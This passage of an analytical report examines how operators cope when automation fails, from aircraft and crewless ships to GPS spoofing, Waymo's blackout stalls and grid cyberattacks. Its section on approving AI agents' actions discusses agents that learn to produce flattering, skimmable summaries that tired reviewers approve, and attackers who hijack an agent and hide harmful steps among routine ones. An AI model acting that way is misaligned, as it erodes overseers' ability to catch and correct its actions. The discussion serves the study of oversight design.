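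NASA then had a computer work the throttles. The pilot chose a flight path and a heading, and the computer adjusted the engines many times a second to hold them. Test pilot Gordon Fullerton landed an F-15 fighter this way in April 1993 and an MD-11 airliner in August 1995. This division of work made sense because the pilot only had to make slow decisions about where to go, while the computer handled the fast corrections that people make badly.

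Neither aircraft was damaged, however, and Fullerton could have taken back the normal controls at any time. A real hit may also damage an engine or tear a wing, which changes how the aircraft responds to thrust. In 2003 a missile struck an Airbus A300 cargo aircraft leaving Baghdad and drained its hydraulics, and the three crew members landed it with the throttles alone, without the help of such a computer. This case shows that such a landing is possible after a real hit, but not how often it would succeed.

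When some control surfaces still work, a computer can use them to compensate for those that don't. An F-15 has a movable tail surface on each side, and the two normally move together to raise or lower the nose. If one jams, moving the other also rolls the aircraft, so the computer must cancel the roll with the ailerons on the wings. In general, the computer searches for a combination of movements that produces the pitch, roll and yaw the pilot has asked for without exceeding any surface's limit. It needs current information about the effect of each surface, because damage changes those effects.

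In the mid-2000s NASA tried to have a flight computer learn, during flight, how a damaged aircraft handles. On a modified F-15, a neural network compared how the aircraft moved with how it should have moved and adjusted the controls to reduce the difference. Engineers simulated two kinds of damage in software, a jammed tail surface and a change that made the aircraft less stable.

With the second kind, the frozen tail surface, adaptation generally improved control of the nose, but the aircraft became prone to rolling from side to side as the pilot's corrections and the computer's reinforced each other. The pilot and the computer were both adapting to the same damage at once, without a way to determine how much of the aircraft's movement the other had caused. A design that looks good by itself may therefore behave worse with a person in the loop.

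Good compensation has another cost. Suppose an aircraft can produce 20 units of roll in either direction. Damage destroys half of this capacity, and a bent wing needs 8 of the remaining 10 units just to stay level. The computer supplies them and the aircraft flies straight. The pilot makes gentle turns that need 1 or 2 units, and everything feels normal. Then a gust on the landing approach calls for 4 units in the direction that has only 2 left, and the aircraft rolls out of control. (These figures are invented.)

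Without the computer, the pilot would have had to hold the stick hard over and would have known that something was badly wrong. By compensating, the computer hid the damage, as Bainbridge described automation hiding faults in process plants. The compensation is still needed, since the pilot might not reach the runway without it. But the pilot also needs to know how much control remains in each direction, which is a single quantity per direction and much easier to take in than a full account of the damage.

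### Ships with nobody aboard

Another way to deal with the limits of human operators is to remove the crew. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) built the USX-1 Defiant to test whether a ship designed from the start to carry no people could operate at sea for long periods. The 180-foot ship has no bunks, galley or passageways. DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo* says it is meant to operate for up to a year without human intervention, while MarineLink's *Arc to Supply Power Management, Electrical Systems for USV Defiant* (2026) gives a figure of up to 90 days.

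Defiant's first ocean voyage, in September 2025, covered more than 1,100 nautical miles in five days, from Washington State to Port Hueneme in California. There it docked and left harbour several times under its own control and reached nearly 20 knots. With nobody aboard, it also took on water, in place of fuel, through a refuelling hose from a crewed ship. It sailed another 1,000 nautical miles that month, then spent the winter in Long Beach while engineers made changes to improve its reliability. By late March 2026 it was in acceptance trials for new navigation and machinery-control software.

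This is a good start, but five days is far short of 90, let alone a year. The programme manager, Greg Avicola, has called reliability the hardest remaining problem with no one aboard to maintain the systems. In May 2026 Marine Technology News' *Hyliion USX-1 Defiant USV Chosen as Launch Platform for KARNO Core* (2026) reported plans to test four low-maintenance generators that designers could spread around the ship, so that one fault or hit would not necessarily stop them all. In November the boat company Arc announced that it would supply an electrical system that diagnoses faults and can resolve them by itself. Both accounts rely on suppliers' descriptions, and the equipment has yet to be proved on Defiant.

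The Maritime Executive's *Prototype Warfare* (2026) reports that in the summer seven companies began sea tests of other unmanned systems chosen by the Navy.

Panter and Falcone (2022), in *Feedback Loops and Fundamental Flaws in Autonomous Warships*, doubt that engineering can remove the problem. Their main argument is that the computers monitoring a ship's power and cooling also need that power and cooling to run. If weeds clog a seawater intake, the cooling weakens, the computers overheat, and the ship can no longer detect the next fault. A sailor would have seen the pressure change and cleaned the intake. Sailors also hear an odd noise in a diesel engine, or push a loose circuit card back into place after a storm.

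Panter and Falcone use the example of the Mayflower, a crewless research ship. A failed metal coupling on its generator ended its first attempt to cross the Atlantic, and it had an electrical problem on its second, successful one. People ashore caught both faults in time because they were in constant contact with the ship. A warship may not have that help, because an enemy can jam the link and each transmission may give away the ship's position. Panter, a former naval officer, and Falcone, then chief engineer of a Littoral Combat Ship, argue from experience and give no failure rates. Defiant's distributed generators partly address their concern, though spare equipment helps less if all of it draws on the same clogged intake.

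Removing the crew settles some of the questions from the Shadwell trials. Nobody aboard can be hurt, trapped or late to notice an alarm, and a navy can accept the loss of such a ship more readily than the loss of 95 sailors, so stopping and waiting for rescue is a tolerable fallback in peacetime. Panter and Falcone point out that in war an enemy could board a stopped ship and use what it finds to get into the fleet's networks. Someone would then have to decide remotely, with whatever data still arrives, whether to recover the ship or sink it.

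## Surveys and records of systems in daily use

Trials like these last a few hours or days, and the people taking part know that something will go wrong. Records of daily use cover thousands of ordinary shifts, but they are harder to interpret because crews report only some of what happens and the organisations that publish the figures often have an interest in what they show.

### Satellite navigation near war zones

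Airliners work out their position partly from GPS satellite signals. Jamming drowns out these signals, while spoofing supplies false ones that the receiver accepts as real. *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from the air traffic control body CANSO, reports that airlines began to notice much more of both in August 2023, especially on flights over or near conflict zones.

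The most detailed account from people in the industry is OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024). OPSGROUP, a membership organisation for people who run international flights, brought together 950 pilots, controllers, regulators and engineers for six weeks. They found no case of anyone targeting a particular civilian aircraft. With few exceptions, states were spoofing GPS as part of regional conflicts, and airliners happened to be in range.

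GPS spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in early 2024 and about 1,500 a day by August, an increase of 400 percent (OPSGROUP says 500). OPSGROUP's *Technical Guide GPS Spoofing* (2024) gives a total of 41,000 flights for the month to 15 August. The breakdown by region comes from the positions that aircraft broadcast, so it does not depend on crews noticing or reporting spoofing. It is still incomplete, because analysts can't tell where spoofing began if jamming came first. The 12 worst-affected regions, led by those around Cyprus, Tel Aviv and Cairo, account for only about 16,600 of the 41,000 flights.

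OPSGROUP also surveyed almost 2,000 flight crew. About 70 percent rated their concern about the effect on safety as very high or extreme, and 91 percent rated it at least moderate. The survey was voluntary, and crews who had been through a bad flight were probably more likely to respond. The ratings also measure worry, which is a poor guide to how well crews coped.

Between January and July 2024, controllers at one unnamed control centre filed 2,021 reports of jamming or spoofing. In 382 of them, or 19 percent, the aircraft could not navigate by itself and a controller had to give it headings to fly. The reports also included 36 terrain warnings and eight climbs made without the controller's agreement. The true totals are probably higher, since controllers don't report everything. The 19 percent may be too high, though, because controllers are more likely to report a flight that needed help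 than one that did not.

### How one false position spreads

A jammed receiver stops giving a usable position, but the crew can still navigate with ground radio beacons or inertial sensors, which track the aircraft's own movements. A spoofed receiver sends a false position, altitude, time and date to other equipment, and crews cannot isolate it from all of that equipment.

| Equipment | What it takes from GPS | What spoofing can do |
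|---|---|---|
| Flight computer and map | Position | Show the aircraft in the wrong place and steer it off its route |
| Clock | Time and date | Jump to a date in the past or future |
| Text messages to and from controllers | Time, through the clock | Make the ground system reject messages as too old or not yet sent |
| Terrain warning | Position and altitude | Sound false warnings, often later in the flight |
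| Weather radar | Position, through the terrain-warning computer | Fail to show thunderstorms |
| Position broadcast | Position | Show controllers and other aircraft a false location |

The flight computer can compare GPS with other sources, but it may reject correct information and keep the false GPS position. The computer stores the location of each ground beacon, so if GPS places the aircraft far from its true position, the computer may reject signals from nearby beacons because they seem too distant. Some newer computers look for the most accurate source, and a spoofed receiver can report that its data is very good. Many inertial systems built since about 2010 also use GPS to correct themselves, although they keep a separate, uncorrected position as well.

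Spoofing can cause problems even after it stops. A flight from Delhi to Newark on 1 August 2024 encountered spoofing early on, and its tracking was unreliable for the rest of the journey. A receiver may also look normal to the crew while it still holds false data. The Wall Street Journal (2024) reported that in July 2024 the crew of a Boeing 787 aborted two landings, one from only 50 feet up, because the loss of a GPS signal had triggered a series of instrument faults.

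### What crews ignore or switch off

OPSGROUP's greatest concern was the terrain warning. Its basic form measures height above the ground by radio, and spoofing does not affect it. The enhanced form warns of terrain ahead by comparing the aircraft's position with a stored map, which gives the crew more time but depends on GPS. Spoofing can cause it to produce false warnings even after good signals return.

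In *GPS Spoofing WorkGroup 2024* (2024), a notice announcing the workgroup, OPSGROUP wrote that crews were "starting to get used to ignoring" warnings they had once always followed. The Irish Times' *You can no longer fully trust your onboard systems* (2025) quotes a concern that pilots who discount fake warnings may dismiss a real one.

OPSGROUP advises crews approaching a spoofing area to stop the flight computer from using GPS, set the clock to run on its own, put away the head-up display and, where approved procedures allow, switch off the look-ahead terrain warnings at cruising altitude. Switching off the warnings is sensible at 35,000 feet, which is above every mountain, but the crew must remember to switch them back on before descending, and they may still be false then. The terrain warning system and weather radar also remain exposed to spoofing after GPS is removed from the flight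 computer.

Some of this was foreseeable from the simulator experiment with A320 pilots, in which 12 of the 30 switched off a terrain warning that kept sounding falsely. Conditions in service are harder in at least one respect, because a false GPS position can affect the map, the clock and the warnings on the same flight, whereas each simulated attack affected one system and left the pilots with others to check against.

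Crews in service also seem worse at noticing problems than the simulator pilots, who expected some kind of attack and so probably looked harder. Controllers regularly saw aircraft leaving Larnaca, Tel Aviv and Beirut stray from their departure routes, sometimes towards danger areas or restricted airspace, and the crews often didn't know.

Air traffic controllers saved the straying flights by using radar, which does not rely on the aircraft's GPS. This is good evidence for keeping an independent source of information, more so than for relying on the crew's own awareness. However, a controller who is steering one aircraft has less attention for the others, and spoofing tends to affect several aircraft in the same area at once.

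### Remote help for driverless cars

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had the same difficulty on a larger scale in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark.

Waymo's cars drive themselves but can request advice from remote staff. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 of these agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Each agent answers a question from one car, usually within seconds, and then returns to a common pool. Agents do not watch the cars, and a car can reject their advice. The job therefore needs little broad situational awareness and looks like a narrow task that a person can do well.

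In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo says it tracks requests by city, time of day and expected mileage to make sure it has enough staff. It adds that the cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers.

The timeline below combines Waymo's (2026) account to the California regulator with the city's records in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

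| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights go dark, and the cars cope |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| 3:00 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| 5:00 pm | Requests to remote staff rise well above normal |
| 5:28 pm | City staff first call Waymo about a car blocking an ambulance |
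| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends rides, and city staff call again about the ambulance |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives the most reports of trouble with driverless cars |

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes asks an agent to confirm that it is safe to go and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company adopted these checks out of caution when it had few cars, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. In this blackout, cars all over the affected area were sending the same question. Waymo does not explain why the surge in requests came five hours after the first lights failed. The surge began at about sunset, which may be a coincidence.

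Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. Later accounts of more than 1,500 stalled cars, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), confuse stops with cars. More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and Waymo told KQED that its own crews or tow trucks had to collect 62 cars. Waymo says the stops also include ordinary traffic delays, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day.

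By that measure, most of the automation worked. The failures still did disproportionate harm, because a car waiting at a junction blocks everyone behind it. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late, and another car held up a fire crew heading to a burning building. Some of the cars also blocked each other. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed out that staff may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

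The power cut increased demand for help and made help harder to get. It knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and a Waymo spokesperson quoted by LightSource said that poor connections had delayed some answers. In its filing to the regulator, Waymo mentioned only the volume of requests. Emergency dispatchers, who were taking 43 percent more calls than on an average day, called Waymo's hotline 31 times. One of those calls lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold.

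Neither Waymo nor the city is a neutral source. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo at first withheld the number of stops as a trade secret. Waymo has not published how long the stops lasted. The city, which wants stricter rules for driverless cars, logged 42 incidents that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and believes it missed many because its staff were busy. The two also disagree on small points. Waymo knows of two cars that emergency crews had to move, while the city counts at least four such incidents.

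### Why staffing for average demand fails

A well-staffed help desk can collapse. In an invented example, 800 cars each send one request an hour, or about 13 a minute in total, and each request takes an agent 30 seconds. Ten agents can answer 20 a minute, so they have a third of their time to spare. As long as the cars run into trouble independently, the desk soon catches up after busy moments.

Now suppose the lights go out, and each car needs a confirmation after every ten minutes of driving. The agents can still answer only 20 requests a minute, so each of the 800 cars gets an answer once every 40 minutes. Each car drives for ten minutes and then waits for 30, so at any moment 600 of the 800 are standing still.

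An eleventh agent would cut the wait only to about 26 minutes. Clearing the queue would take roughly 40 agents, four times the normal number, or cars that needed help a quarter as often. The company would have to pay the 30 extra agents to sit idle on ordinary days, or find them within minutes when many cars needed help at once. Average demand is a poor guide to how many agents the company needs, because the average comes from days when the cars had unrelated problems.

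The San Francisco fleet did much better than this example, but the mechanism seems the same. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right but incomplete. Someone at Waymo needed to see that hundreds of separate questions had one cause, though the agents did not need to understand the whole city. About 55 minutes passed between the surge and the suspension of rides.

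Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. The second measure is the stronger fix because it reduces the demand instead of reporting it sooner, but it is specific to power cuts. An earthquake could make every car request help at once about some other problem, and a message about the emergency presumably has to reach the cars over networks that the emergency may have damaged.

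Waymo said at a March 2026 hearing that it had improved its staffing for major incidents but gave no numbers, according to KQED. The county transport authority reports that the company also withheld its ratio of remote operators to cars (SFCTA, 2026). California now requires companies to answer emergency crews within 30 seconds. It also lets local emergency officials order cars out of an area electronically, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A company could meet the 30-second rule by hiring people to answer calls, but that would not move the cars any faster.

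Asking people less often removes some human checks, and the value of those checks is hard to judge from outside. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office that is openly critical of the industry, says that none of the seven companies he questioned would disclose how often remote staff step in. It also describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information. One case can't show how often agents are wrong, but putting them under more time pressure is unlikely to make them more accurate.

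### Approving the actions of AI agents

Many AI agents also stop repeatedly during a task to ask for permission to continue, and the user is supposed to judge whether each step is correct and safe.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that in this arrangement "oversight degrades the overseer". Frequent requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Meanwhile, the agent produces plans and records faster than anyone can read them. Mitchell and colleagues also expect users' skills to fade, as Bainbridge expected of plant operators.

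They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company treats approvals as a sign of success when it trains or evaluates an agent, tired users will reward confidently worded summaries that are easy to skim. Later versions may then produce more of these summaries, which makes careless approval even easier.

The paper is a position paper and reports no experiment or count of how often users approve, interrupt or stop reviewing, so its case depends on other people's studies. In one of the closely related studies, experienced developers supervising programming agents took the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The programming-agent experiment described earlier, in which people fixed 39 percent of silent defects, suggests that this assumption can leave many defects unfixed.

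Mitchell and colleagues also cite less direct evidence, such as reduced brain connectivity in people who used AI to write essays, though those people were writing and not supervising. They cite personal accounts by developers and a doctor who found it hard to stay engaged, which make the problem believable but don't show how common it is. The evidence is better for the claim that people lose skills when AI does their work than for the stronger claim that supervising an agent damages the ability to supervise. To test the stronger claim, researchers would have to follow the same supervisors for months. The feedback loop is a prediction, though the paper cites findings that people prefer and trust AI models that flatter them.

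However, people who approve fewer individual actions may be directing their attention better. Suppose an agent asks for 100 approvals a day and the user has 50 minutes to review them, or 30 seconds each. If the agent carries out the 90 routine actions without asking, the user has five minutes for each of the other ten. Someone who stops reviewing every step and intervenes only when something looks wrong could also be supervising well. Mitchell and colleagues accept part of this argument, since they recommend limiting which actions need approval and letting users review related actions together.

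Approval rates alone cannot show how carefully people review an agent's actions, because careful and careless reviewers both approve nearly everything when the agent makes few mistakes. If an agent makes a mistake in two of every 100 actions, a perfect reviewer approves 98 percent of its actions and someone who approves everything approves 100 percent. If it makes a mistake once in 1,000 actions, the perfect reviewer approves 99.9 percent, which is almost impossible to tell apart from 100 percent.

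Mitchell and colleagues suggest better measures. A company could check whether review time rises with the complexity of the task, or whether users ask for more information when the stakes are higher. It could also plant known errors and count how many the user catches, much as airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. A user who catches 15 of 20 planted errors is paying attention, whatever their approval rate. The paper acknowledges that these measures are a form of workplace surveillance, and that people who know their employer is timing their reviews can leave the window open for longer.

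Directing the user's attention to ten actions also relies on whoever, or whatever, chooses them. If a harmful action is among the 90 that the agent carries out without asking, the user will not catch it by spending five minutes on each of the ten. The sorting may be good enough in ordinary use, because most harmful mistakes involve actions that anyone would recognise as risky, such as deleting files or sending money. But an attacker who has taken over the agent has every reason to choose an action that looks routine.

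## Investigations of accidents and cyberattacks

After a serious accident or attack, investigators try to establish what the equipment did, what the operators could see and what they thought was happening. They can sometimes do this second by second, which is impossible with a survey. Unlike the operators at the time, however, investigators know how the event ended.

### Air France 447 and Qantas 32

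On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night, on autopilot, with 228 people aboard. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were in the cockpit. The aircraft measured its speed with three Pitot probes, small tubes that face into the airflow. Ice crystals probably blocked them, and the speed readings dropped sharply. The engines and control surfaces still worked normally.

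Without consistent airspeed readings, the autopilot disconnected. The flight computers also switched to a reduced mode that no longer stopped the pilots from stalling the aircraft. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The times below come from the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, France's civil aviation accident investigator.

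| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | One co-pilot takes the controls and soon pulls the nose up |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display becomes correct again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
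| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone aboard |

No speed display was wrong for much more than a minute. A bigger problem was that nothing in the cockpit identified the fault. Several computers had detected it, but each reported only the effects on its own functions, such as the loss of the autopilot or stall protection. One message gave a maximum speed but none gave a minimum, which may have made the pilot at the controls more afraid of flying too fast. Another alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning, and neither co-pilot ever mentioned the stall.

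Some of the cues were misleading. Guidance bars on the main display disappeared and came back, at times indicating that the pilot should raise the nose. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then treated the readings of the wing's angle as invalid. So it was silent when the stall was at its worst and started again when the pilot lowered the nose. At least twice, the pilot seems to have responded by pulling up, which silenced it.

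The other co-pilot tried to help by switching the right-hand display to a backup source of speed. The original source was about to recover, but the backup had not recovered, so the switch left a false speed on the flying pilot's display.

The crew did not use the procedure for this fault, which was to set a nose angle and thrust known to be safe without a speed reading. BEA's simulation of about the first 50 seconds suggests that at first they needed only to keep the wings level and leave the nose where it was. If the pilot had made no inputs at all, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, but its nose angle and altitude would have changed very little. Neither co-pilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude, and their practice session for lost airspeed readings had not included the stream of failure messages.

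BEA concluded that designers had relied on the crew to keep the aircraft steady and then diagnose the fault. The same surprise left the crew unable to do either, so both safeguards failed together, as the two feedwater computers would if they shared a programming error. BEA asked regulators to consider a dedicated warning for this fault, a display of the wing's angle to the air, and guidance bars that do not return by themselves. Giving a crew a few specific facts at the right moment, as these changes would, is a much more modest aim than broad situational awareness.

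Seventeen months later, an engine burst on a Qantas Airbus A380 as it climbed out of Singapore. *Uncontained Failure* (Lacagnina, 2013) reports that pieces of the turbine went through the wing, ripped open a fuel tank and cut large bundles of wiring. This resembled combat damage more than the blocked probes did, because one event disabled parts of many systems. The crew heard two bangs at 7,000 feet, and dozens of fault messages followed. Limiting the rate of alarms might have spaced the messages out, but it would not have reduced the number of faults in the aircraft.

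The crew spent about 50 minutes working through the messages, roughly 65 times as long as the Air France crew had before the continuous stall warning. This also gave them time to question the computers' prompts. For instance, they decided not to transfer fuel between tanks because they could not be sure that the fuel system was intact. They landed in Singapore nearly two hours after take-off, and nobody was hurt. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013) credits the crew with managing the situation and completing the actions required for a "multitude of system failures".

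The A380 had five pilots in the cockpit, two more than usual, because of a check flight. They could divide the work, which probably helped, but the two flights differ in too many ways for us to tell how much. The A380 was badly damaged but remained controllable, its crew knew that something had broken, and it could circle near an airport in daylight. Extra pilots are useful if there is time to divide the work among them, but the third pilot on Air France 447 reached the cockpit when the aircraft was already deep in the stall. BEA thought that by then only a crew with an exceptionally clear understanding of the situation could perhaps have recovered.

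### A destroyer that still had its steering

A crew can also respond to a failure that has not happened. Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the US destroyer John S. McCain was entering the crowded Singapore Strait. According to The Maritime Executive's *USS McCain* (2017), ten people were on the bridge, including the captain. The helmsman was struggling to control both course and speed, so the captain ordered a sailor at the neighbouring station to take over the speed.

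During the transfer, a sailor mistakenly moved control of the steering to the neighbouring station. The helmsman found that the wheel had no effect and reported a loss of steering. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* that steering was available throughout, but from the other station.

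The crew's response made things worse, according to findings reprinted in the boating magazine PassageMaker. The sailor now in charge of speed slowed only the port throttle, which made the ship turn faster to port, towards the tanker Alnic MC. Nobody on the bridge noticed because nobody was checking how that sailor carried out the orders. Sailors in the emergency steering compartment at the stern then briefly put the rudder the wrong way while trying to regain control. The ships collided about three minutes after the report of lost steering, according to GlobalSpec, and ten sailors died.

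Washington Examiner's *’30 seconds’* reports that the crew of the USS John S McCain could still have avoided the collision half a minute before it happened. They only needed to know who had the steering, and a large indicator that everyone on the bridge could see might have been enough. According to Naval Today's *‘Sudden turn’ of USS John S McCain caused fatal collision*, Singapore's investigators found that the crew probably did not know the steering system well enough to work this out, because of poor training and familiarisation.

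The design also made the mistake easy. According to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S McCain Collision*, two people normally had to act before steering moved to another station, but in the backup manual mode the crew was using, one person could move it alone. Air France 447 also lost a protection when its computers changed mode. Fallback modes generally carry this risk because engineers simplify them to depend on fewer parts, and may remove safeguards against human error in doing so.

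Two years later, the US Navy said it would replace the touchscreen throttles on its destroyers with physical ones. Two levers in different positions are easier to notice from across a bridge than two numbers on a screen.

### False readings and lost controls

Nobody was trying to mislead the crew in these accidents, whereas the Stuxnet malware was built to mislead operators by replaying old readings. It attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges spin gas at high speed. Before researchers discovered it in 2010, it had been changing how the centrifuges ran while operators saw normal operation. Analysts outside Iran have estimated that it helped destroy about 1,000 centrifuges.

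Iran has not published an investigation, so what the operators believed is largely guesswork. The centrifuges were an unreliable design that often broke anyway, so operators could naturally have blamed ordinary faults. Watching the screens more closely would not have corrected that belief, and might have strengthened it. The evidence that something was wrong was that the machines were breaking too often. A separate speed or vibration sensor, wired to its own display and out of the malware's reach, could have exposed the difference between what the screens showed and what the machines were doing.

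By contrast, the Ukrainian grid operators attacked on 23 December 2015 could see what was happening but could not stop it. Intruders had been inside the electricity companies' networks for months. That afternoon they took over the operators' computers and opened circuit breakers at one substation after another. Some operators watched the cursor move across the screen by itself. Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016) describes the result, at three companies, as the first publicly acknowledged power cut caused by a cyberattack. Booz Allen, a consultancy, says more than 225,000 customers lost power.

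The attackers also made recovery harder. They corrupted the software in the devices that carried commands to the substations, so the control rooms could not close the breakers remotely. They switched off the backup power for a server room and a telephone system, and damaged the hard drives of many computers. The companies therefore sent crews to close the breakers by hand. Power was back within about six hours, but the companies had to keep operating parts of the grid manually long afterwards.

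E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by the electricity industry's information-sharing centre and a security training institute, compiles publicly available information. The physical outcome is well established, but no equivalent of a cockpit recording exists, so accounts of what individual operators saw are less certain than the timeline of Air France 447. A later attack provides some evidence that manual switching is valuable. Slowik (2018) recounts that when attackers cut power at a Ukrainian transmission substation in December 2016, the company changed to manual operation and began restoring power in 30 minutes.

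### Thirty sites and a heating plant in Poland

On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. The *Energy Sector Incident Report*, by Poland's computer emergency response team, CERT Polska, describes the attacks on the substations that connect the farms to the grid. At most sites, the attackers loaded corrupted software into the unit that reports to the grid company and receives its commands, causing the unit to restart repeatedly. They also reset communication devices, changed their passwords and gave them unreachable network addresses.

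The grid companies could no longer monitor the sites or control them remotely. These substations normally have no staff, so nobody was there to read the gauges or work the switches. But the farms kept generating electricity, because generation did not depend on the damaged link. In effect, their fallback was to carry on without instructions, which was safe that day. CERT Polska warns that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation too, but calculates that losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the grid.

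Repairing many small sites by hand is slow even if each repair is easy. For example, a company with five crews that needs four hours per site, including the drive, would restore one damaged site in four hours but 30 sites in 24 hours. These figures are invented, and the real farms did not share one set of crews. Waymo had the same difficulty in the San Francisco blackout.

The attackers also tried to wipe the computers of a large plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million customers. Security software detected and blocked the malware, so the defence did not depend on an operator noticing anything at that moment. However, signs of an intruder had appeared months earlier.

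A smaller heating plant, serving about 50,000 residents, fared worse. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the attackers' route from a wind farm, through a private mobile-data network, to a plant controller that still had its factory password. At about 7:00 am, the attackers stopped the controllers for a steam turbine and the water treatment system and locked those controllers with new passwords.

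Contractors happened to be doing maintenance, so staff assumed that the contractors' engineers had made a mistake. At about 7:30 staff began resetting the controllers and loading backup copies of their programs. This restored the plant after a short outage, and no customer lost heat. The attackers stayed in the network until about 10:10 and could presumably have stopped the controllers again. The resets erased records that the investigators later wanted.

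### Would more awareness have helped?

In these cases, how well the operators did only partly matched how well they understood their situation, which suggests that awareness alone did not decide the outcome.

| Case | What the operators believed | Correct? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | Unclear, though one pilot seems to have feared flying too fast | No | Crash |
| Qantas 32 | An engine had failed and damaged many systems | Yes | Safe landing |
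| USS John S. McCain | The steering had failed | No | Collision |
| Natanz | Probably that some centrifuges were faulty | No | Centrifuges destroyed |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Someone else was controlling the grid | Yes | Power cut, then manual repair |
| Smaller Polish heating plant | A contractor had made a mistake | No | Short outage |

The Ukrainian operators understood the attack but could not prevent the power outage because they had lost the controls. Their understanding did lead them to stop relying on the computers and send people out. Staff at the Polish plant were wrong about the cause but still recovered, because reloading a good program restarts a stopped controller whatever stopped it. When a repair works for several causes, operators do not have to diagnose the fault first, which is often the slowest and least reliable step. Designers could extend this idea by making disconnection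 from outside networks a standard first step after any unexplained shutdown. At the Polish plant, this would have shut the attackers out even though staff blamed the contractor.

More awareness would probably have saved both Air France 447 and the sailors on the McCain, but in each case one specific fact would have been enough, and the equipment already had it. The aircraft's computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, and the ship's control system must have held a record of which station had the steering. Asking crews to be more aware in general is a weak remedy when the equipment has the fact they need but does not display it clearly.

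### When manual fallback worked

"Manual" meant something different in each case, and only the Ukrainian fallback was independent of the equipment that had failed. In Ukraine, a person at a substation closed a breaker that needed no computer. The A330's pilots flew through the same computers as before, with fewer protections. On the McCain, the backup manual mode was still a computerised system in which control could shift between stations.

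The Ukrainian companies also still had crews who were used to switching by hand, and their grid was less automated than many. A company that had removed the manual controls, or let its field staff go because remote control was cheaper, could not have switched by hand. Keeping the controls and staff costs money every year and produces nothing on an ordinary day, so they are easy to cut.

The Air France pilots had working controls and were qualified to fly, but they lacked the skill to fly an airliner by hand at 35,000 feet. That takes small, careful inputs, which the autopilot normally makes. The co-pilots had never received training in this skill, so their case differs from the one Bainbridge worried about, in which skills fade with disuse. Their total flying experience, 6,547 hours for one and 2,936 for the other, did not make up for the missing training.

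Manual recovery also required time. A grid can be without power for the few hours it takes staff to arrive by van, as long as hospitals and other essential users have generators. The Polish plant could stay shut down while staff reloaded its programs. An airliner that has lost its speed readings cannot stop, but it can fly steadily at a safe nose angle, which would have given the crew the time they lacked. Manual recovery in these cases worked best when the system was already in a safe condition that could last until people arrived or finished thinking, which is a reason to design that condition before the manual procedure.

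These six cases are too few to prove a rule, and they were not chosen at random. They are famous because they were unusually harmful, unusually successful or the first of their kind.

### Judging decisions by their outcomes

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning that it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 by giving people accounts of historical events. Those who were told how an event ended judged that ending more likely than those who were not told, and were largely unaware that the knowledge had influenced them.

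The Air France pilots heard 54 seconds of stall warning among other alerts, while their speed readings were unreliable and after brief earlier warnings had stopped by themselves. The warning looks impossible to miss to anyone reading the timeline, because the reader already knows that the aircraft is stalling. A fair judgement has to start from the cues the pilots had, including the misleading ones, which accounts of the accident tend to leave out because they turned out not to matter.

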